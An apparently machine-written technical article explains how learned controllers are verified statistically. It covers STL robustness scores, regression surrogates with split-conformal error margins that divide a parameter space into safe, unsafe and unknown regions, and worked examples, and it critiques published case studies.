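# Verifying learned controllers by fitting regression models to temporal-logic robustness over regions of parameter space

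## Learned controllers, their parameter spaces and the robustness of a requirement

A learned controller, such as a neural network that has learned to steer by trial and error, gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. Engineers can simulate such a controller from any starting condition, but they can rarely prove that it behaves correctly from all of them. In regression-based partitioning, an engineer runs the simulator at sampled conditions, scores each run against a formal requirement, and fits a regression model to the scores. The engineer then uses the model, with an allowance for its error, to divide the space of conditions into safe, unsafe and unknown regions. *Probabilistic Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Conformal Regression* (Fan, Qin and Deshmukh, 2020) described an early version for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled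 by software. *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further.

### The closed loop and its parameters

A control system has two parts. The plant is the physical thing, say a car or an aircraft, and the controller decides what the plant should do next. At fixed intervals the controller reads the state of the plant (position, speed, angle) and sends back an action, which usually stays in force until the next reading. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, write this closed loop in one line:

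x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t))

Here x_t is the state at step t, π is the controller and f is the plant. Each action changes the state that the controller reads next, so a small error can grow from step to step. Checking the neural network on its own is therefore not enough.

One example is the mountain car, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley and has to get up the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak for a direct climb, so a good controller first backs up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Qin and colleagues let the car start at any position between −0.7 and 0.2, with any velocity between −0.5 and 0.5, and require it to pass position 0.45 within 10 time units. Each pair of starting position and velocity is a parameter value θ, and the rectangle of all such pairs is the parameter space Θ.

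Besides starting conditions, parameters can be constants of the model, such as a mass, or they can describe an input that varies over time. For example, a piecewise linear input signal with k segments takes k + 1 numbers, one for the start of each segment and one for the end of the last. In a blood glucose simulator that Qin and colleagues used, the parameters are the sizes of a patient's meals, so a day with five meals has a five-dimensional parameter space.

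The simulator is a function from θ to a run, which is a list of states at successive times. Fan and colleagues assume that it is deterministic, so the same θ always produces the same run. Gusts of wind or sensor noise therefore have to enter through θ, as an additional input signal. The method requires no other knowledge of the system, so the simulator can be a black box containing a network of any size. This also matters in practice because, as Sakano and colleagues point out, regulators often have to judge a system by its behaviour without seeing its internals.

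The user must also supply a probability distribution over the parameter space to describe how often each starting condition is expected to occur. Every percentage in a later guarantee is relative to this distribution. To work on a region S inside Θ, one keeps only the samples that fall in S, which amounts to dividing the density there by the total probability of S. In the mountain car example, the rectangle has area 0.9, so a uniform distribution has density 1/0.9, or about 1.11. On the left half of the rectangle alone, the density doubles to about 2.22. If the car nearly always starts at rest near the valley floor, a uniform distribution gives most of its weight to starts that hardly ever happen, so "95 percent of starts succeed" may be true under one distribution and false under the other.

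### Writing down the requirement

The requirement on a run needs a precise form as well. Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for requirements on real-valued signals over time. Its smallest statements are inequalities such as "x > 0.45". One combines them with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators that refer to time:

- "always within [a, b], φ" holds if φ is true at every moment between a and b time units from now;
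- "eventually within [a, b], φ" holds if φ is true at some moment in that interval;
- "φ until ψ, within [a, b]" holds if ψ becomes true at some moment in the interval and φ stays true up to then.

The operators can be nested, as in this example from Fan and colleagues, "eventually within [0, 2], always within [0, 8], |x| < 0.3". Within the first two time units, the signal must settle between −0.3 and 0.3, and it must then stay there for eight more. Requirements for actual neural controllers are similar. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, includes a neural network that positions a levitating magnet. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the requirement that, roughly, from second 1 to second 37, whenever the magnet is further from its reference position than a set tolerance, it must return within the tolerance in at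 most two seconds and then stay there for one second.

A plain verdict of true or false would be of little use to a regression model, which needs numbers. STL has a second reading that supplies them. The robustness ρ of a run measures by how much the run satisfies the requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). One computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Requirement | Robustness at time t |
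|---|---|
| g(x) ≥ c | g(x(t)) − c |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always within [a, b], φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| eventually within [a, b], φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| φ until ψ, within [a, b] | the maximum, over t′ between t + a and t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to t′ |

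"Always" acts as a long "and" over time, so its score is a minimum, and "eventually" acts as a long "or", so its score is a maximum. The score of the whole run is the value at time 0. The run depends only on θ, so its score does too, and ρ(θ) denotes that score from here on. If the score is positive, the run satisfies the requirement, and if it is negative, the run violates it. Fan and colleagues count a score of zero as satisfaction.

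Here is an invented six-sample run of the car, with two requirements. Within [0, 5], the car must eventually get past 0.45 and must always stay to the right of a barrier at −0.60.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x | −0.50 | −0.62 | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| x − 0.45 | −0.95 | −1.07 | −0.85 | −0.40 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| x + 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

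For the "eventually" requirement, ρ is the maximum of the third row, 0.04, so the car just reaches the goal. For the "always" requirement, ρ is the minimum of the fourth row, −0.02, because the car has backed slightly past the barrier at time 1. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives −0.02, and joining them with "or" gives 0.04. If the barrier is moved to −0.65 and the car has to stay in front of it only until the car passes 0.45, the requirement becomes an "until" requirement. The car first passes 0.45 at time 5, with margin 0.04, and its smallest distance from the barrier before then is 0.03. The robustness is the smaller of these margins, 0.03.

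The table has no entry between times 1 and 2, and the car may have backed further in that interval than either sample shows. For this reason, Fan and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the interpolated simulation and not for whatever happens between its points. Khandait and colleagues report that the competition's independent checker could not confirm some failures found by FalCAuN, because FalCAuN discretises signals before testing them and does not account for what happens between observed points.

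Robustness can also switch units within a single requirement. A benchmark with an automatic gearbox has the requirement "if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds". "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness ρ is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). Suppose the engine peaks at 3,200 and the speed at 40. Then ρ is the larger of 200 and −5, which is 200, in revolutions per minute. If the engine peaks at 2,900 instead, ρ becomes −5, in units of speed. A regression model over Θ has to fit both scales at once, and an error of 5 means something quite different on each. Sakano and colleagues interpret robustness one rule at a time because it is not calibrated across formulas.

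### Kinks and jumps

Because these rules take minimums and maximums, the slope of ρ can change abruptly as θ varies, even if the car's position at each fixed time varies smoothly with the starting condition. This happens where the moment that determines the score switches from one time to another.

In a simplified example, the starting position is fixed, the velocity v varies from −0.5 to 0.5, and the car has two chances to reach its goal. Its margin is v − 0.05 on the first climb and −v − 0.05 on its return from the opposite slope. "Eventually" takes the larger of the two, so ρ = |v| − 0.05, which has a sharp valley at v = 0. A least-squares quadratic fitted to evenly spaced samples of this function rounds off the bottom of the valley. It predicts about +0.04 at v = 0, where the true value is −0.05, and so classifies a violation as a success. "Always" produces upward kinks, and at their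 tips the same rounding underestimates ρ, which is a less dangerous mistake. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they add kinks of their own.

Jumps are worse, and they can occur when the controller chooses from a list of discrete actions, usually by taking the one with the highest score. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Once a second, its neural networks score nine possible advisories to the pilot, including "do not climb" and several orders to climb or descend, and the system issues the one with the highest score. Two nearly identical encounters can fall on either side of a tie between climbing and descending. If the pilot obeys with the middle acceleration that the benchmark allows, about 9.4 feet per second squared up or down, the aircraft's altitude differs between the two encounters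 by 9.4 feet after one second, and the difference is growing at 18.8 feet per second. The requirement is a vertical separation of more than 100 feet from the intruder at each of ten steps, so ρ is the smallest separation over those steps minus 100. It can differ by many feet between the two encounters, however close their starting points are.

A switch of action does not always make ρ jump. Later actions may bring the runs back together, or the moment that determines ρ may come before the switch. Where ρ does jump, a continuous regression model cannot follow it, however much data is available. The model must pass through the values in between, so close to the jump its error is at least half the jump's height on one side or the other. Khandait and colleagues treat robustness as discontinuous in general. Part-X, a partitioning tool in their competition, assumes only that robustness is locally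 continuous.

### What other methods deliver

Falsification is the search for a single run that violates the requirement. A search algorithm proposes a θ, the simulator runs it, and the robustness ρ measures how close the run came to failing. The algorithm uses ρ to choose the next θ and stops when ρ drops below zero. The 2026 competition included tools based on reinforcement learning, on decision trees and on a large language model that suggests the next inputs. Anyone can replay a failing run to confirm the violation, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no failing run exists. For example, on the levitating magnet with the original tolerance, uniform random sampling found a failing run in all ten trials, after 39 simulations on average. With a slightly looser tolerance, it found none in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each, while one of the guided tools still found a failure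 in nine trials out of ten.

Statistical model checking draws values of θ from the distribution, records whether each run passes, and tests whether the overall probability of passing exceeds a chosen level. As few as 59 independent runs, if all pass, are enough to state with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of runs would pass, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. Rare failures take more work to assess. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) covers importance sampling for them, which deliberately generates dangerous scenarios and then corrects the estimate for having done so. Both methods give a single result for the whole of Θ, so an engineer might learn that 80 percent of the car's starts succeed without learning which ones.

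Reachability analysis covers all runs from a box of initial states at once. At each step, a tool computes a set that is certain to contain every state the closed loop can reach. If that set never touches the unsafe states, the requirement holds for every point in the box. A verifier is sound if its "satisfied" verdict guarantees this. The tool needs the equations of the plant and the weights of the network, and the set it computes is larger than the true one, with an excess that tends to grow at each step. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also names the curse of dimensionality as a difficulty.

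In the competition results that Sasaki and colleagues published in July 2026, four sound verifiers attempted 12 benchmarks and settled most of them, often in seconds. But no controller had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers, and the set of solved instances was essentially the same as in 2025. To verify a drone with twelve state variables, CROWN-Reach split the initial box into 1,024 pieces and ran for almost an hour. CORA verified the same drone in 33 seconds, and JuliaReach reached no verdict. A benchmark in which one spacecraft docks with another remained unsolved. CORA's simulations of it looked stable, but the set it computed to enclose the trajectories blew up.

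Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe the wider field similarly. Methods that propagate sets through the loop need highly accurate, deterministic models and have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Certificate methods look for a function whose properties imply safety, for instance one whose value cannot cross a boundary during any run. They scale better but cover fewer kinds of requirement, and a certificate that is itself a trained network may lack the properties it needs. Many of the best current robot controllers are transformers or diffusion models, which existing analysers still largely cannot handle. Manganaris and colleagues expect the field to accept somewhat weaker guarantees in exchange for scale.

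### What a labelled map adds

Regression-based partitioning divides Θ into regions and labels each one safe, unsafe or unknown, with a bound on the robustness to expect there. The method needs only a simulator, but its labels rest on sampled runs, so "safe" is a statistical statement and weaker than the verdict of a sound verifier. Qin and colleagues note that checking a requirement for all of the infinitely many values of θ is undecidable in general, so some weaker guarantee of this sort is hard to avoid for a complicated system.

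Other black-box methods do not show which regions of Θ are safe. Falsification finds isolated failing points, and statistical model checking gives an average. Sakano and colleagues, who also use a black-box method, summarise the robustness of 100 runs of a driving policy in a few scores and use them to decide what to retrain, but they do not address how well those runs cover the possible conditions. A map of Θ addresses this question. Developers can use its unsafe regions to see where training has fallen short. Its safe regions can define an operating regime, the use that Qin and colleagues stress. If a supervisory program sets the parameters, each safe region becomes a conditional contract that an engineer can cite in a safety case: the requirement holds with at least a stated probability as long as θ stays in the region. For the mountain car, a supervisor could hand over to the learned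 controller only from positions and velocities inside a safe region and use a different controller elsewhere.

The map requires separate simulations for each region. Qin and colleagues concede that statistical model checking may need fewer simulations to reach its single guarantee.

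## The loop of sampling, fitting, bounding and splitting

A loop produces the map of Θ by taking one region at a time, trying to label it, and splitting it into smaller regions if that fails. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) wrote the loop out as pseudocode in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, a revision of their first paper on the method. Qin, Xian and colleagues (2022) presented the method in a conference paper, *Statistical Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, and Qin and colleagues kept the labelling steps unchanged in the 2024 journal article.

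### The algorithm line by line

The user supplies Θ and its distribution, the simulator, the STL requirement, a regression method, the miscoverage level α (the permitted probability of a wrong interval) and a minimum region size. A worklist starts out with a single region on it, Θ itself. The algorithm then repeats these steps until the worklist is empty:

1. Take a region S off the worklist.
2. Draw m parameter values independently from the distribution, restricted to S.
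3. Simulate each one and compute its robustness ρ.
4. Fit a surrogate μ̂, a regression model that predicts ρ from θ, to some of the runs, and use the others to obtain an error margin d.
5. Find the lowest prediction v_min and the highest prediction v_max over S.
6. If v_min − d is above 0, label S safe.
7. If v_max + d is below 0, label S unsafe.
8. If neither holds and S has reached the minimum size, label S unknown.
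9. Otherwise, split S and put the pieces on the worklist.

The map keeps each labelled region's interval, from v_min − d to v_max + d, so it also shows the margin by which runs in a safe region satisfy the specification.

The following argument justifies steps 6 and 7. If the surrogate's error at some θ in S is at most d, then ρ(θ) is at least μ̂(θ) − d. No prediction in S is lower than v_min, so ρ(θ) is also at least v_min − d, and the run passes if that number is positive. The same argument with the signs reversed justifies the unsafe label. If the optimiser sets v_min a little too low or v_max a little too high, the argument still holds, because the interval only becomes wider.

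The margin d bounds the error with probability at least 1 − α for a new θ drawn at random from S, and a "safe" label is correct with at least the same probability. Fan and colleagues use α = 0.05 in all their case studies. They also define a surrogate whose error bound holds at every point of S, which would let step 6 prove the requirement for the whole region, but they consider such a bound hard to obtain in general.

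Step 2 requires new simulations in every region because the probability is an average over the region that the samples came from. Suppose the error stays within d for 95 percent of the starts in Θ. The other 5 percent could all lie in one corner that holds a tenth of the probability, and then half of the starts in that corner would break the bound. So the margin for Θ can't be assumed to hold with the same probability in a part of it. Discarding the draws that fall outside S adds little computation. If S holds an eighth of the probability, 100 usable values take about 800 draws, but only the 100 need a simulation.

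Qin and colleagues point out that a piece could also reuse any of its parent region's simulations that fall inside it, although their prototype does not do this. Reuse would save time, but those runs have already influenced the decision to split, so they are no longer a fresh random sample.

Splitting helps because the robustness usually varies less over a small region than over a large one, so v_min and v_max move closer together. The surrogate also tends to become more accurate, since m runs now cover a smaller region. The minimum size ensures that the splitting eventually stops. The user sets it separately for each parameter, as a fraction of Θ's width, and a region counts as too small only when it is below the limit for every parameter. For the mountain car, the loop would keep splitting a box that is narrow in position but still wide in velocity.

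### A worked example in one dimension

Let Θ be the interval from 0 to 1 with a uniform distribution, and let the surrogate be μ̂(θ) = 0.8 − θ. A real run fits a new surrogate to each region, but in this example every fit returns the same line. The margin d is 0.15 on all of Θ, 0.10 after the first halving, and 0.04 after the second and third. The loop stops splitting a region once its width reaches the minimum of 1/8.

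| Region S | v_min | v_max | d | Interval for ρ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.15 | [−0.35, 0.95] | split |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.10 | [0.20, 0.90] | safe |
| [0.5, 1] | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | [−0.30, 0.40] | split |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.04 | [0.01, 0.34] | safe |
| [0.75, 1] | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | [−0.24, 0.09] | split |
| [0.75, 0.875] | −0.075 | 0.05 | 0.04 | [−0.115, 0.09] | unknown |
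| [0.875, 1] | −0.2 | −0.075 | 0.04 | [−0.24, −0.035] | unsafe |

In the final map, [0, 0.75] is safe, [0.75, 0.875] is unknown and [0.875, 1] is unsafe. The loop processed seven regions with 100 runs each, so building the map took 700 simulations.

The region [0.5, 0.75] barely qualified for its label. Its lower bound is 0.01, and with a margin d of 0.06 instead of 0.04 it would have been split again. Because d comes from a random sample, a second run of the procedure could easily produce a slightly different map.

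The width of each interval is v_max − v_min plus 2d, which is 1.0 + 0.30 for the whole of Θ and 0.125 + 0.08 for the unknown region. More halving would shrink v_max − v_min towards zero, but it would shrink d only if the surrogate improved. If d stayed at 0.04, no region containing a prediction between −0.04 and 0.04 could get a safe or unsafe label. The surrogate makes those predictions for θ between 0.76 and 0.84, so 8 percent of Θ would remain unknown however small the regions became.

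The loop also never returns to a region it has labelled, so it can't correct a wrong label. In this example, it labelled [0, 0.5] after one round of sampling. If runs starting in a narrow slot, say 1 percent of that region, failed, 100 random draws would miss the slot more than a third of the time.

### Two meanings of "unsafe"

In the pseudocode, "unsafe" means that a random start from the region violates the requirement with probability at least 1 − α, so nearly all of the region fails. In the experiments, Fan and colleagues also used a second rule for regions that reached the minimum size without a label. They called such a region unsafe if they could find one failing run in it, and unknown otherwise.

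One failing run proves that the controller fails, but only at a single point. In the worked example, suppose the surrogate is exactly right. Then runs from θ above 0.8 fail, which is 60 percent of the unknown region [0.75, 0.875]. A hundred random draws are practically sure to include one of them, so the second rule labels the whole region unsafe, although 40 percent of its starts succeed. The map would then show 75 percent safe, 25 percent unsafe and nothing unknown. Even if only 5 percent of a region failed, the rule would almost always label it unsafe, because 100 draws would include a failure with probability 99.4 percent.

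The published percentages are hard to explain without this rule. For the mountain car, Fan and colleagues report 88.72 percent of Θ as safe, 11.28 percent as unsafe and 0.00 percent as unknown. Θ must contain a boundary between starts that reach the goal and starts that do not. Where the boundary crosses a box, a surrogate that follows ρ predicts both positive and negative values, so the interval contains zero whatever d is. After the box is split, the boundary still crosses some of the smaller boxes. Steps 6 to 8 alone should therefore leave a thin chain of unknown boxes along the boundary, except where it happens to follow the edge of a box or the surrogate misses the crossing. The second rule labels those unknown boxes unsafe. Qin and colleagues report the same percentages in 2024 without describing the rule, so their "unsafe" probably has the wider meaning too.

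"Unknown" also changes meaning and now refers to a box of minimum size in which no failing run was found but the bound was still not good enough. Such boxes cover 0.80 percent of Θ for one requirement on a lane-keeping controller.

The second rule does not change the safe regions, so it does no harm to an engineer who wants a safe operating regime. It is useful to a developer looking for faults, because each recoloured box comes with a concrete failure to study. But anyone who reads the unsafe share of Θ as a failure rate will overestimate how often the system fails.

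The rule also treats large and small regions differently, since it applies only to small regions that have no other label. Because d does not have to cover the largest errors, the algorithm as written can label a larger region safe even when one of the simulations it used there failed, yet label a tiny region unsafe because of a failing run.

### Earlier three-way partitions

Sorting parameter values into passing, failing and undecided regions is usually called parameter synthesis, and it predates the regression method. In *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019) study it for systems that move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on unknown parameters. They call a region accepting if every parameter value in it satisfies the requirement, rejecting if none does, and inconsistent if it contains both kinds.

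One of their examples imitates a six-sided die by tossing two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities p and q. The requirement is that a "two" comes up with probability at least 3/20. That probability has an exact formula:

p(1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Two fair coins (p = q = 1/2) give 1/6, which meets the threshold, but p = 2/5 and q = 7/10 give only 1/10, which is below it. On the rectangle where p runs from 1/10 to 9/10 and q from 3/4 to 5/6, the formula's value is at most 1/9, which is also below the threshold, so the whole rectangle is rejecting.

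Regression is unnecessary with a formula like this because there is nothing to estimate. A solver searches the rectangle for a violating value, and if it proves that none exists, the rectangle is accepting. A faster method, parameter lifting, lets a parameter take different values in different states, within its bounds, and checks the worst case. This includes combinations that cannot occur, so the method sometimes fails to accept a rectangle with no violating values, but it never accepts one that contains them.

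Junges and colleagues distinguish regions that are merely not accepting from regions that are rejecting, a distinction blurred in the 2020 experiments. One violating value shows only that a region is not accepting. To call the region rejecting, one has to verify the opposite requirement over all of it. They would call a small box with some failing and some passing runs inconsistent, whereas the second rule classifies it as rejecting.

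The two procedures also stop differently. The border between accepting and rejecting values is usually curved, and rectangles can follow it only by becoming ever smaller. The procedure with an exact verifier therefore ends when accepting and rejecting rectangles together cover a percentage of the parameter space set by the user. It can reach this target because an exact verifier can always get closer to the border. The regression loop may never reach such a target. In the worked example, 8 percent of Θ can never get a label while d is 0.04, so a loop with a target of 95 percent would run forever. The regression loop instead stops at a minimum region size, which guarantees that it ends.

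The loop more closely resembles the one in *Parameter Synthesis for Hybrid Systems with an Application to Simulink Models* (Donzé, Krogh and Rajhans, 2009), which also uses simulations to divide a parameter space into safe, unsafe and uncertain sets, and refines the uncertain sets until they fall below a chosen diameter. The 2009 method uses sensitivities, the derivatives of a run with respect to the parameters, instead of fitting a regression model. Suppose a drone that starts from θ = 0.5 is at height 2.0 at some moment, and the sensitivity of its height to θ is 3. For θ between 0.4 and 0.6, the estimated heights at that moment lie between 1.7 and 2.3.

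A set of parameters is safe if its estimated states all stay clear of the forbidden states, and unsafe if they all lie inside the forbidden states at some moment. To check the straight-line estimate, Donzé and colleagues make it twice for a piece of the set, once from the centre of the whole set and once from the piece's own centre. If the two estimates differ by more than a tolerance, the piece stays uncertain.

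This takes about one simulation per region instead of a hundred, but the tool needs the system's equations to compute the derivatives. The estimated set may also omit states that the system can reach, and the tool gives no probability of that happening. The regression loop needs only pairs of θ and ρ, and its margin comes with a stated probability. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues cite the two earlier papers, so those papers are precedents rather than documented sources.

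### What the loop assumes

The loop requires deterministic runs, a known distribution over Θ and a simulator that one can run as a black box.

Determinism in the simulator affects what a label means more than it affects the margin d. The theorem behind d holds for any joint distribution of θ and ρ, so d would still be valid if the simulator had some randomness. But the same start could then pass on one run and fail on the next, so "safe" would describe runs instead of starts. A safe region could contain starts that fail half the time, as long as they were rare there. One failing run would also no longer show that its θ always fails.

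The distribution can have any shape, but the m values must be independent draws from it. An engineer therefore can't compute the margin from simulations that a falsification tool has already run. The tool chose them to get close to a failure, so the margin would not have the stated probability. A regular grid of starting points has a similar problem, because its points are not independent draws.

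The method makes no assumption about how smoothly ρ varies, but it requires a simulator that can start from any chosen θ. Records of ordinary operation are a poor substitute, even if they follow the right distribution, because the loop needs m new runs in each region it examines, and few records will fall inside a region that is an eighth or a hundredth of Θ.

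## Error margins from held-out simulations

The labels on the map are only as reliable as the error margin d. The simplest way to get d, fitting the surrogate μ̂ to all m runs in a region and measuring its errors on those same runs, tends to make d too small, because a model fits the runs it has learned from better than it predicts new ones. A flexible model may even pass through every run and show no error. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that intervals based on such errors can fall far short of their stated coverage.

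Fan et al. and Qin et al. therefore use split conformal inference, which measures the regression model's errors on runs that were not used to fit it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits the method to Papadopoulos et al. The verification papers use the version from Lei et al.

### From sorted errors to a margin

For each region, the procedure has five steps:

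1. Split the m runs at random into two halves of n = m/2 runs each.
2. Fit μ̂ to the first half.
3. For every run in the second half, the calibration set, compute the absolute error |ρ(θ) − μ̂(θ)|.
4. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest.
5. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the k-th smallest error as d.

Suppose α is 0.2 and the nine calibration runs have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.30. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so d is the eighth-smallest error, 0.11. At a new start where the surrogate predicts 0.25, the interval for ρ goes from 0.14 to 0.36. d would still be 0.11 if the largest error were 30 instead of 0.30.

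### Why the margin holds

By the theorem, if the m runs and one new run are independent draws from the same distribution, the new run's error is at most d with probability at least 1 − α. The proof uses only the rank of the new error.

Call the calibration errors R₁ to Rₙ and the new error Rₙ₊₁. The surrogate depends only on the other half of the runs, so it gives the new run no special treatment. The n + 1 errors are therefore exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. If no two are equal, Rₙ₊₁ is as likely to be the smallest as the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It exceeds d only if at least k of the calibration errors are smaller than it, in other words if its rank is above k. Hence

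P(Rₙ₊₁ ≤ d) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only increase this probability. Without ties, it is also less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the margin is not much wider than necessary.

The "+ 1" in the formula for k accounts for the new run. Without it, an engineer with 20 calibration errors and α = 0.05 would take the 19th smallest, and the probability that the new run's error is no larger would be 19/21, or about 90 percent.

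The proof holds for any regression method, any shape of ρ and any number of parameters. A poor surrogate has large errors and so gets a large d, without changing the probability. But that probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new starts, so an unlucky calibration set can give a margin that fails more often.

The same d also applies to the whole region. In the gearbox example, if the surrogate is wrong by 50 revolutions per minute in enough of the runs, d will be about 50, and a region where the speed margin ρ is 5 cannot be labelled safe. Qin and colleagues leave error margins that vary with θ to future work.

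Lei and colleagues also describe two methods that do not set half the runs aside. Full conformal inference, the original form, adds a new θ and a candidate robustness value to the data, refits the model, and ranks that pair's error among the others. It has the same guarantee, but it needs a new fit for every θ and candidate value, which is impractical when the loop has to search a whole region for the lowest prediction. The jackknife leaves out one run at a time, and its intervals do not have this guarantee for a finite sample.

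### From a point to a region

The theorem gives the interval [μ̂(θ) − d, μ̂(θ) + d] at each θ. All of these intervals lie inside the region's interval, [v_min − d, v_max + d], so the robustness of a random start in S falls in that interval with probability at least 1 − α.

In the earlier example with the sharp valley, ρ = |v| − 0.05 for velocities between −0.5 and 0.5. The fitted quadratic's lowest prediction is about +0.04, so the whole region would look safe from the surrogate alone. But if the velocities are uniformly distributed, 5 percent of the errors exceed 0.07, so the margin d will be about 0.07 and v_min − d about −0.03. The interval then contains zero, so the loop splits the region instead of labeling it safe, which would have been wrong because a tenth of the starts fail.

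In this example, the region's interval is barely wide enough to cover 95 percent of starts. Almost 5 percent have a robustness below the interval's lower end, because the surrogate makes its largest errors where its predictions are lowest. Where the errors are spread more evenly, the interval covers more than 95 percent of starts, because a start with a high prediction can have a robustness far outside its own interval but still inside the region's.

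A safe label depends only on errors where the surrogate predicts too high a value. An engineer interested only in safe regions could sort the signed errors μ̂(θ) − ρ(θ) instead. The same proof would then give a margin for the lower end of the interval that is never larger than d.

With signed errors, the guarantee holds even if the surrogate is a constant. For 19 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the next run's robustness is then at least as high as the lowest of the 19 with probability 95 percent. A fitted surrogate is still useful because it predicts ρ at each θ and shows where in the region the robustness is low.

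### How many simulations the margin needs

For α = 0.05 and an equal split, the numbers are as follows.

| Runs m | Calibration runs n | k | Margin d | k / (n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | no finite value | – |
| 38 | 19 | 19 | largest error | 95.0% |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | largest error | 95.2% |
| 100 | 50 | 49 | second-largest error | 96.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 476 | 25th-largest error | 95.0% |

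The k-th smallest of n errors exists only if k ≤ n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. The minimum number of calibration runs is therefore 19 for α = 0.05, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001.

Fan and colleagues state that their method can potentially provide the guarantee they need "with any number of samples", and Qin and colleagues repeat the claim. They contrast this with statistical model checking, where the number of runs depends on the desired guarantee. They reason that a surrogate fitted to few samples has larger errors, which widen the interval but leave the probability unchanged. This is correct with 19 or more calibration runs. With fewer, there is no k-th smallest error, and Lei and colleagues set the bound to infinity. The guarantee then holds trivially, because every number lies between minus infinity and infinity, but every region's interval contains zero, so no region can be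 labelled safe.

This affects the artificial-pancreas experiments of Qin and colleagues, which they list at the 95 percent level with 10 simulations per region. The only split they describe is into equal halves, so n is 5 and k is 6, which is more than n. No other split would have worked, because even with all ten runs in the calibration set, k would be ⌈11 × 0.95⌉ = 11. Full conformal inference has the same limit, since the new error is the largest of 11 with probability 1/11, or about 9 percent, which is more than the 5 percent allowed. Yet they label all of Θ safe in four of the five experiments, which requires a finite margin. If the program used the largest of the five errors as d, the theorem supports a probability of 5/6, or 83 percent, instead of 95.

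A second set of results suggests that the program used finite margins with too few runs. Qin and colleagues compared their intervals with other risk estimates, again at the 95 percent level, using between 5 and 1,000 simulations per region. With an infinite margin, the loop would have to split every region down to the minimum size, so the smallest samples should have produced the most regions. But in one series they report 31 regions with 5 simulations per region, 61 with 10 and 2,485 with 100. A different minimum region size could explain part of this difference, but they do not mention one. The problem does not affect their other case studies, including the mountain car and the lane-keeping controller, which used 100 simulations per region.

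With just enough calibration runs, d depends on the single largest error. Suppose 2 percent of the starts in a region lie close to a jump in ρ and have very large errors. With 20 calibration runs, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one of them uses such a start, which makes d very large. With 50 runs, it takes at least two such starts, which has a 26 percent chance of happening, and with 500 runs it takes at least 25, which almost never happens. With few calibration runs, the same region could therefore be labeled safe the first time the procedure is applied and split the next.

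*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* notes that the two parts do not have to be equal. Out of 100 runs, an engineer could use 81 for fitting and 19 for calibration. The surrogate would probably be more accurate than with an equal split, but d would be the largest of 19 errors instead of the second largest of 50. Using 41 runs for fitting and 59 for calibration would make d the third-largest error, but the surrogate would be fitted to about half as many runs as with the 81/19 split.

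### Stating the error rate and the confidence separately

The 95 percent in the conformal guarantee combines the risks of an unrepresentative calibration set and an unusual new start. A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound separates these risks, using a significance level η for the first and an error rate ε for the second. With confidence 1 − η, the margin fails for at most a fraction ε of new starts. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) covers both guarantees for split conformal prediction and calls the PAC guarantee a tolerance region.

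Held-out errors are enough to derive such a bound. Let d be the largest of the n errors, and let q be the error size that a fraction ε of all starts exceed. The margin d is too small only if all n errors are below q, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = η = 0.05, keeping this probability to at most η takes 59 runs, as in the earlier calculation for statistical model checking, compared with 19 for the conformal margin. For ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, it takes 688.

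### QuantiVA

In *QUANTIVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) used a PAC margin to partition driving scenarios. They tested Interfuser, a neural driving system from 2023 that ranked first at the time on the leaderboard of the CARLA driving simulator. Their nine test cases come from five kinds of scenario, such as a car braking ahead or a pedestrian crossing at a junction. Twelve parameters describe each case, eight of them for the weather. Interfuser has to stay at least 0.2 metres from other road users at every 0.05-second step, so ρ is the smallest distance during the run minus 0.2.

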